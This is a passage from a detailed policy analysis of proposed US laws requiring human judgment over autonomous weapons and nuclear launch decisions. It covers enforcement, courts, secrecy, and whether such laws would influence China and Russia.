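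The committee's definition of "appropriate levels of human judgment" classifies weapons by the danger they would pose if they failed, not by the role a person plays in using them. A weapon is at Level 1 if its failure would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and at Level 2 if the risk would be moderate or high. An armed loitering munition would almost certainly be at Level 2, so it would have to undergo the full list of tests, whereas a Level 1 system would face only the relevant ones. The definition doesn't require a person to approve the target, watch the flight or do anything else.

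The ban on lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment" uses a phrase that the committee defined only for another part of the section, so the phrase may keep its old, flexible meaning in the ban. Whether or not it does, the Pentagon could launch the loitering munition and say that the commander had exercised enough judgment beforehand.

The supervision requirements are also weaker than summaries suggest. Weapons would have to let operators supervise and intervene only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design." The Pentagon could argue that supervision isn't appropriate for a drone built to work without a radio link. These qualifiers largely answer the complaint that the law would ground weapons whenever an enemy jammed them, but they also remove much of what the requirement seemed to add. Elsewhere in the same section, the committee would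 require personnel to "consistently monitor" deployed autonomous weapons with AI, with no such qualifier. If lawyers read that duty literally, personnel could not meet it for a drone that was out of contact.

Coons and Reed's original bill called for "continuous and rigorous human oversight," which the committee changed to "appropriate human oversight." The bill would have exempted a weapon without continuous monitoring only if the secretary found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and notified Congress, and no defense committee objected within 30 days. The committee replaced this with an exception for weapons that home in on a single target a person has designated and don't have to distinguish among possible targets, so the loitering munition wouldn't qualify.

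The committee would also replace the Directive's three approving officials with verification by the under secretary for research and engineering, or by anyone the defense secretary designated, in consultation with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The under secretary for policy would not have to take part. Emil Michael, who opposed Anthropic's limits, was the research under secretary during the dispute over them. The committee's review is broader in some respects, since it starts before prototyping and each verification expires after three years. But a rewritten Directive could require only one approving official without violating the statute.

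Kelly's U.S. Senate bill would have required the Pentagon's testing director, whose job is to find faults in weapons, to certify any weapon capable of attacking without supervision. An independent team would first have had to try to jam and deceive the weapon. The committee kept a role for the testing director but gave verification to the office of the research under secretary, whose job is to develop the technology.

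Beyer's bill would probably forbid this use of the drone for five years. A commander can't verify a target that the drone hasn't found yet, unless lawyers let the commander verify a whole class of targets in advance.

### A ship that defends itself

All the main texts on conventional weapons would allow at least some automatic missile defense. The committee would exempt much the same supervised defenses as the Directive does, and Beyer would exempt missile defenses generally. Kelly's bill would not prohibit weapons that intercept incoming threats as long as people supervise them.

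The committee's exemption is broader than the Directive's, which lifts only the senior review. The committee would also exempt the same weapon from its policy on human oversight and its design requirements. The testing duties apply only to systems under that policy, so the weapon would be exempt from those too. The Directive would still cover the ship for now, but if the Pentagon weakened it, the statute would provide little protection.

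The exemptions don't apply to the committee's bans, so the ship would still need appropriate human judgment before using lethal force. Shooting down an uncrewed missile probably isn't lethal force, but shooting down an airliner by mistake would be. A supervising sailor with authority to stop the system would probably satisfy the human judgment requirement, even if the sailor had too little time to act.

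### Enforcement through money and oversight

The committee set no penalty for breaking its bans. A funding prohibition like the one in the 2023 bill would have more legal force because of the Antideficiency Act, the law against spending money that Congress hasn't made available. Agencies must report violations of the act to the president and Congress, and an official who knowingly and willfully violates it can go to prison for up to two years. The ban in the 2023 bill also covered money for "any fiscal year," so Congress would not have had to renew it.

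In practice, officials are unlikely to face the criminal penalty. In 2014, the Obama administration transferred five Taliban prisoners from Guantánamo Bay in exchange for Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) concluded that the Pentagon had therefore violated the Antideficiency Act by spending money it didn't legally have. The Pentagon disagreed, and nobody was charged. Prosecutors work for the same executive branch that would have ordered the spending, and no official is known to have been convicted under the act.

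A spending ban works better before a system is built, when a program manager needs a lawyer's approval to sign a contract. The 2023 bill restricted using an automatic launch system but did not cover building one, so it would apply only at the point of use, when little could be done to enforce it.

The Pentagon's inspector general could examine whether a weapon had gone through its required review, just as it examined the civilian protection center. But the defense secretary can block an investigation that involves sensitive operational plans or intelligence, as long as Congress is notified, and the president can fire the inspector general, as Trump did in January 2025. GAO is more independent because it works for Congress, but it can only report and recommend. Either office could show more easily that a review never took place than that a commander's judgment was "inappropriate."

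Congressional committees have more leverage, since their members can see classified programs and influence budgets. For example, two sections of the committee's own bill limit travel money for the under secretary for research and engineering, who would verify autonomous weapons, and another limits travel money for the defense secretary's office. Committees can also withhold funds from a program until a report arrives, or hold up nominations. Using this leverage depends on members wanting to confront the Pentagon, which is less likely when the president's party controls the committee.

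The veto that Coons and Reed proposed for unsupervised weapons would have given a single committee real power, but it would have been vulnerable in court. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't block executive action through a vote of one chamber. Congress must instead pass a bill and present it to the president. The same reasoning applies to a committee veto.

### Military lawyers and unlawful orders

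Military lawyers will decide most of these questions before anyone outside the Pentagon hears of them. The committee would require a legal review before development and another before fielding, in coordination with the department's general counsel. A clear statute would help a lawyer who wanted to object, but lawyers serve under officials who may want a different answer. In February 2025, Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force.

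Service members must obey lawful orders and refuse plainly illegal ones. Military law presumes an order is lawful, so anyone who refuses risks a court-martial. If a statute banned automatic nuclear launch, the head of Strategic Command could refuse an order to turn on such a system. General John Hyten, who then held that post, said in 2017 that he would tell a president if a nuclear order was illegal, and that the two would then look for lawful options.

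A missile crew, by contrast, checks that an order is authentic, but valid codes don't show whether a president or a computer chose the strike. A fully automatic system might have no crew to refuse. The duty to disobey would therefore have to apply months or years earlier, to the officers and engineers asked to build the system or switch it on.

It would do little about the loitering munition. Few lieutenants would risk prison over whether a colonel's judgment had reached an "appropriate" level.

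### Why courts would rarely hear a case

A person who sues in federal court must show a concrete injury of their own, and citizens who only want the government to obey the law usually can't. Members of Congress and soldiers have had similar difficulty. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court dismissed a suit by legislators who said a law had reduced their power. Army captain Nathan Smith sued in 2016 over the legality of the war against the Islamic State, and a judge ruled that Smith lacked standing and that the case raised political questions unsuitable for a court.

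Even people who have been injured need a law that lets them sue. In 2019, the Supreme Court allowed the Trump administration to keep using Pentagon money for a border wall because the groups challenging it probably had no right to enforce the spending limit. Foreign victims of a drone strike would face these obstacles and others, including the government's privilege to withhold state secrets. A contractor that lost business for refusing to let its product be used illegally would have a better chance, as Anthropic's lawsuits suggest. Congress could give particular people a right to sue, but judges would still be reluctant to review battlefield decisions.

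The executive branch could also argue that the law is unconstitutional because the president is commander in chief and Congress can't direct how the forces fight. But the Constitution gives Congress the power to fund the military and make rules for it, and in *Little v. Barreme* (1804) the Supreme Court held a naval captain liable for a seizure that followed the president's instructions but went beyond what Congress had allowed. A ban on automatic nuclear launch is easier to defend than most limits, since the president could still order a launch and would be barred only from handing the decision to a machine. A rule about how a commander approves each drone strike comes closer to directing a battle. Courts are unlikely to settle the question, so a president who believed the limit was unconstitutional might ignore it, and Congress would have to respond with its own powers.

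### What secrecy hides

The record of the Directive's senior review shows how little outsiders can check. In 2019, nearly seven years after the Directive took effect, the Pentagon said no weapon had needed the review. That could mean the military wasn't building such weapons, perhaps because the review discouraged it. It could also mean program managers had designed or labeled their weapons to fit an exemption. And if, as claimed, officials didn't know how to start a review under the old Directive, some weapons may have needed one and not received it.

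The Pentagon has disclosed little since. In November 2023, the Associated Press reported that the Pentagon wouldn't say whether it was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon. In July 2026, Just Security found no reports that the United States had authorized offensive weapons of this kind, but it also found no direct statement from the Pentagon that it wasn't deploying them. Congressional committees may know more, because they should now receive notices of waivers and reports on approvals and deployments.

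Writing the review into a statute wouldn't solve this problem. If the Pentagon announced in 2030 that every autonomous weapon had passed, the public couldn't tell whether the reviews had been careful. Congress could require a yearly public count of the weapons that officials had reviewed, approved, rejected and exempted, without naming any of them. If officials had reviewed none despite a budget request of about $54 billion for autonomous warfare, members would at least know to ask why.

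Nuclear command is even more secret. An outsider could eventually learn that a drone had struck the wrong truck, and investigators might find its targeting records. But only a small group would know how software had ranked a president's options, or whether an officer had checked the warning that prompted them. Enforcement would therefore depend almost entirely on people inside the system, and the proposed wording is also weakest for nuclear command.

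## Whether a law would influence China and Russia

Some supporters of codification hope to influence foreign governments as well as future presidents. An essay from the John Quincy Adams Society (2025), an American foreign policy group, recommends writing human oversight of nuclear decisions into federal law while seeking cooperation abroad.

The argument that a law would influence China and Russia starts with their planners not knowing what software American nuclear command uses. If they suspect that a machine could launch American missiles on a false alarm, they have more reason to keep their own missiles ready to fire at short notice. The nuclear pledge may not reassure them, because a government that secretly planned to automate could make the same pledge. A statute is public, only another statute can remove it, and a president who broke it would risk a fight with Congress and officers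 refusing orders. Foreign planners should therefore believe a statute more than a policy, and they might then accept a similar limit themselves.

The last two steps need separate evidence. China could believe an American law completely and still see no reason to copy it.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

A signal is persuasive when an insincere government would find it harder to send than a sincere one. Suppose Chinese analysts see an 80 percent chance that an American administration really wants people to control nuclear launch. A sincere or insincere administration could publish a pledge just as easily, so a pledge would leave the estimate at 80 percent. But if a sincere administration had a 50 percent chance of accepting a statutory ban and an insincere one had only a 10 percent chance, the analysts should raise their estimate to about 95 percent once the ban became law.

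These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it matters how a ban passes. The Senate committee's ban is part of a huge defense bill, which a president might sign for its other provisions. If an insincere administration had a 40 percent chance of accepting the ban as part of that bill, the estimate would rise only to about 83 percent.

A law could matter to China even if it revealed nothing about the president who signed it, because it would also bind the next president. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, treats these two effects, signaling and commitment, as separate mechanisms and credits the political scientist James Fearon with clarifying the difference.

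Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways for leaders to make a signal costly. They can sink costs by spending money up front, for example to mobilize troops. They can also tie their hands by ensuring that they would suffer later for going back on their word, usually because people at home would punish them. In Fearon's mathematical model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this also makes war more likely.

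In Fearon's terms, a ban on automatic launch would mostly tie hands rather than sink costs. The United States would give up little at first because it has no automatic launch system to dismantle. A president who later wanted to automate launch would have to ask Congress for repeal or break the law. But Fearon was writing about threats to fight, and people at home can usually see when a leader backs down from one. If a president secretly changed the launch software, few people would know there was anything to punish.

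Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two more kinds of cost. The sender incurs installment costs over time. It incurs reducible costs up front, but its later actions can shrink them. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds could make a signal more credible when costs were high, but reducible costs could do so even when low.

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the same four kinds of signal to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They count public policy statements as tied hands, spending on test facilities as sunk costs, continuing verification as an installment cost, and investment in more interpretable models as a reducible cost. The paper offers a framework and case studies, so it doesn't measure how much any of these signals changes a rival's mind.

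By this reasoning, Congress could strengthen a launch ban by paying for equipment that can't transmit a launch order without a person's physical action. The equipment would cost money up front, and removing it would take time and involve workers who might disclose the removal. If the military kept the equipment, it would also help to prevent accidents, which would offset some of the expense.

### What other governments promised before the law

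The main nuclear commitments by other governments came before Congress had enacted anything on the subject. The table lists these commitments and later statements. Except in the last row, the dates and wording are those collected by the Arms Control Association.

| Date | Government | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Britain | Human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times |
| August 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Human control and involvement in actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions |
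| November 2024 | United States, China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| December 2024 | United States | Section 1638, the first US statute on the point |
| December 2024 | Russia | Human control as "an important constraint" on weapons that use AI |
| November 2025 | China | Ultimate human responsibility, with relevant weapons under human control |
| 2026 | Russia | A "decisive role" for human involvement and judgment in the nuclear field |
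| November 2026 | United States, China | Human involvement in military decisions, according to a US official's spoken account |

Britain published its promise to keep human control of its nuclear weapons four months before the American posture review came out, and it urged other nuclear powers to do the same. It joined France and the United States in the August 2022 paper without waiting for an American law. But Britain and France are close allies of the United States, so their agreement is weak evidence of how a rival would respond.

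China took longer. In May 2024, Paul Dean of the State Department publicly invited China and Russia to match the three allies' promise, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva the same month to discuss AI. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and that the talks drifted into trade and politics. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that China then resisted nuclear arms talks for months.

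On November 16, 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Vaddi told ChinaTalk that the affirmation was not really an agreement, but that in arms control with China "the same sentence on two readouts" counts as a win. Congress enacted section 1638 the following month.

The Lima statement shows that China was willing to make a promise without an American law. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits the statement to five years of unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University, although Brookings has an interest in that explanation. Biden's memorandum on AI had set an executive rule against automated launch a month earlier, so American executive policy may also have helped.

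China gave up little by agreeing in Lima not to give AI control over nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that neither country had been about to do so, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Each wanted human control for its own reasons, and neither made its decision depend on the other's. If that is right, an American statute passed beforehand would have had little influence on China's choice.

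The statement was also narrower than the nuclear pledge. RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the use of AI throughout nuclear command. An article from Tsinghua CISS, a research center in Beijing, calls the statement "a clear red line." Sun Chenghao, a scholar at the same center, wants to bring in Britain, France and Russia and add detailed methods for assessing and controlling risks, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Sun considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic. The areas the Lima statement left out, such as the software that warns of an attack, would therefore be a greater test of an American law's influence.

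### Russian and Chinese statements since the law

Neither Russia nor China has visibly changed its position because of section 1638. The passages from their later documents that the Arms Control Association quotes don't mention it. That is weak evidence against codification, because section 1638 is only a statement of policy, which foreign governments had little reason to treat as a serious constraint.

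China's white paper of November 2025 goes beyond the launch decision by calling for human control of "all relevant weapons systems," but it does not define "relevant." It also calls for human beings to take "ultimate responsibility." Seven months later, Senator Kelly introduced a bill on "ultimate human responsibility." The similar wording is poor evidence that China influenced the bill, and it would be equally poor evidence of American influence if China adopted the wording of a US law.

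Russia accepts human control in principle but objects to most attempts to define it. In its 2024 comment to the United Nations, it opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law doesn't define them. It also rejected "context-appropriate human control and judgement," which is close to the American standard. Russia would be unlikely to copy a US statute that used either phrase.

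Russia's 2026 report to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty conference promises "strict oversight" by its highest military and political leaders. This promise doesn't require Russia to give up Perimeter, the system that raises the most concern about automated launch. A leader who activated Perimeter in advance could claim to have exercised that oversight, as long as duty officers still sent the final command.

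### The talks between Trump and Xi

President Trump and President Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI. When they met at the White House in September, Xi called for AI to stay "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They also agreed at that meeting to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

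Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes," according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. "SI" stands for "super intelligence," the administration's preferred term for AI.

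This would be much broader than the Lima statement because it would cover conventional weapons too. But in the same interview, Bessent described a rule that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved, and he didn't define "major." Under that rule, a general could order an offensive and let thousands of drones choose their own targets.

Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no mention of this agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that, in China's account, the two countries would keep AI "always under human control." That is broader and vaguer than a rule about military operations. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement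 would work.

In 2024, the US and Chinese governments published the same sentence. The 2026 understanding is easier to deny, and a later president could drop it without contradicting any published text. Still, China was willing to discuss human control of weapons when the US had no binding law on it, which is further evidence that talks don't require a statute.

### When automation makes a threat more believable

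Some deterrence theorists see an advantage in giving up human control. The economist Thomas Schelling compared a nuclear crisis to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees it, because only the other driver can still swerve. An automatic launch system would similarly restrict a leader's choices by making a suicidal threat hard to withdraw. A ban on such systems would also restrict the leader's choices, but to prevent automation.

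Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more effective. They asked members of the British public and members of Parliament to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and warned NATO not to use strike aircraft or missiles. Everyone first read a vague warning, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used either. Vladimir Putin controlled the launch in one version of the threat, and an AI system would launch automatically in the other. Members of the public read one version, while members of Parliament read both in random order.

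| Participants | Chance they gave of Russia using nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line | Support for crossing the line |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower with automation |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher with automation | No significant difference |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference (39.1 versus 38.5 percent) | About 9 points lower with automation |

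The second study was a harder test because it left out a line saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Oddly, the politicians thought nuclear use about equally likely whether or not a computer was involved, but they were less willing to stand firm when one was. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less certain of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

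These results suggest that a government planning an invasion could gain something from automation, and an American law wouldn't remove that incentive for Russia. The experiments tested a threat made in support of an invasion, so they don't show that the United States needs an automatic system to deter a nuclear attack on itself. A short survey is also very different from a crisis, and British politicians may not react as Chinese or Russian leaders would. Schwartz and Horowitz say their findings don't mean states should build these systems, and they suggest international limits as one remedy.

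McGiffin and Lowther feared that rivals would learn from a ban what the United States won't do. An attacker might then hope to kill the president and the likely successors before anyone could order a response. But a ban would remove only the attacker's suspicion that the United States might have an automatic system, and General Cotton had already said publicly that it doesn't. American submarines could still retaliate on a human order, at least while they remained hard to find.

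Putin's threat in the experiments was also backed by outside confirmation, because participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the automatic system was switched on. A launch ban would be harder to confirm, since leaders would have to prove that they don't have such a system.

### Checking a promise about software

Analysts can count missile silos in satellite images, but they can't see whether a computer is allowed to send a launch order. A console that requires an officer's key looks the same whether or not hidden code can bypass the key. Even if foreign inspectors examined the code, an update could change it after they left.

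Neither government is likely to allow such an inspection. Vaddi told ChinaTalk that how each military is integrating AI is "obviously a well-kept secret." Secrecy also protects against hacking, so a country that revealed its code to prove its restraint could expose a weakness to a rival. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues in which many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in an enemy's nuclear command did so. In one scenario, 11 to 21 percent of the groups able to do this launched a nuclear attack.

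A statute could give outsiders more evidence, though it wouldn't solve this problem. If Congress required reports, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, a secret system would be harder to hide from Americans, and so from foreign intelligence services, which follow American politics closely. A ban alone would add much less evidence. China and Russia couldn't offer comparable evidence through their own laws, since neither has an independent legislature or press that could expose a violation. The United States might therefore reassure China without getting equal reassurance in return.

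Governments could also start with something smaller than verification. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) suggests that nuclear powers identify which features of AI systems they find destabilizing. For example, they might discuss whether one program should combine satellite and radar warnings before any person sees either. They could do this without exchanging code, but they would still have to take each other's word for what they had built.

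The possibility that Congress would repeal a launch ban is a smaller problem, because it would have to vote in public, as it did when it ended the ban on research into small nuclear weapons. The vote would give China a warning that it wouldn't get if a president quietly changed a policy. In one respect a statute is harder to undo than a treaty, because presidents have withdrawn from treaties without a vote in Congress, as Trump did with the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. A secret legal opinion that reinterpreted the ban would be a greater danger to its credibility than repeal, because rivals would get no warning.

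### Conventional weapons

The signaling argument is much weaker for conventional weapons because the leading proposal would commit the United States to little restraint. The Senate committee text would allow autonomous weapons and encourage their use. Spending the money the Pentagon has requested for autonomous warfare would be a sunk cost in Fearon's terms, and it would show China that the United States intends to build these weapons in large numbers.

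American diplomacy has also been inconsistent. Two months after American diplomats helped remove human review of AI-identified targets from the proposed UN framework, Bessent announced that humans would always be involved in military decisions made by AI. Chinese officials could reasonably wait to see which position the United States put into practice.

China can say it supports a ban on autonomous weapons because it tends to define them in a way that excludes nearly every one a military would want. Breaking Defense reports that China tends to count a weapon as autonomous only if people can neither oversee it nor shut it off once it is running. In November 2023, 164 countries, including the United States, voted for a UN resolution about autonomous weapons. Russia was one of five that opposed it, and China was one of eight that abstained.

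If Congress passed a strict law, such as the HALO Act's rule against attacking new targets after losing contact, China could praise it and adopt its own version with the narrower definition. Chinese drones could then keep attacking new targets under jamming when American drones had to stop. The risk that a rival would exploit a US law is therefore more serious for autonomous weapons than for nuclear launch. McGuire told ChinaTalk that simply renouncing fully autonomous weapons is probably not "a militarily viable posture."

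Verification is no easier, because the same drone can wait for an operator's approval in one mission and choose its own target in the next. Examining a captured drone can show investigators what it is able to do, but not which setting a commander used.

Even if China and Russia changed nothing in response, a modest law could still be useful abroad. Allies might be more willing to host or buy American weapons that had passed legally required tests, which would ease Senator Gallego's worry about losing access to bases.

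Some weapons fall between the nuclear and conventional debates. Russia's Poseidon is an uncrewed underwater vehicle designed to carry a nuclear warhead over very long distances. A person could order its launch, which would satisfy the Lima standard. Software would then guide it with little or no human contact. McGuire would accept a clear prohibition on fully autonomous nuclear weapon systems because such systems would add little military value. The Senate committee's launch ban wouldn't clearly prohibit them, since it covers the decision to start nuclear use rather than what a weapon does afterwards.

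### What would show that a law had worked

China already says it wants human control, so if it never automates nuclear launch, that won't show that an American law restrained it. To show that the law had influence, researchers would need to find something China or Russia did after it passed that they probably wouldn't have done otherwise.

A new promise would be modest evidence of the law's influence, and stronger evidence if it went beyond earlier promises. For example, China might agree that a person must check a warning of attack before it reaches the leadership. It would be better evidence if China canceled a program, installed equipment that required a human action or let foreign experts watch a demonstration, because these steps are harder to take than adding a sentence to a white paper. Records of internal debates would be better still if they showed officials citing the American statute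 as a reason to accept a limit, but historians might not see such records for decades.

A survey could test part of the claim sooner. Researchers could describe the same promise of human control to foreign security experts, telling some that it is a policy and others that it is a statute, and ask how likely the United States is to keep it. The answers would show what the experts believe, not how their governments would act. But if the experts trusted the statute no more than the policy, the argument would fail, because it depends on foreign governments finding a law more credible.

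Any early response to the law could be hard to interpret because Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026, around when presidents have recently signed the defense act. If China made a stronger promise soon after both events, the summit would be at least as likely as the law to have caused it.
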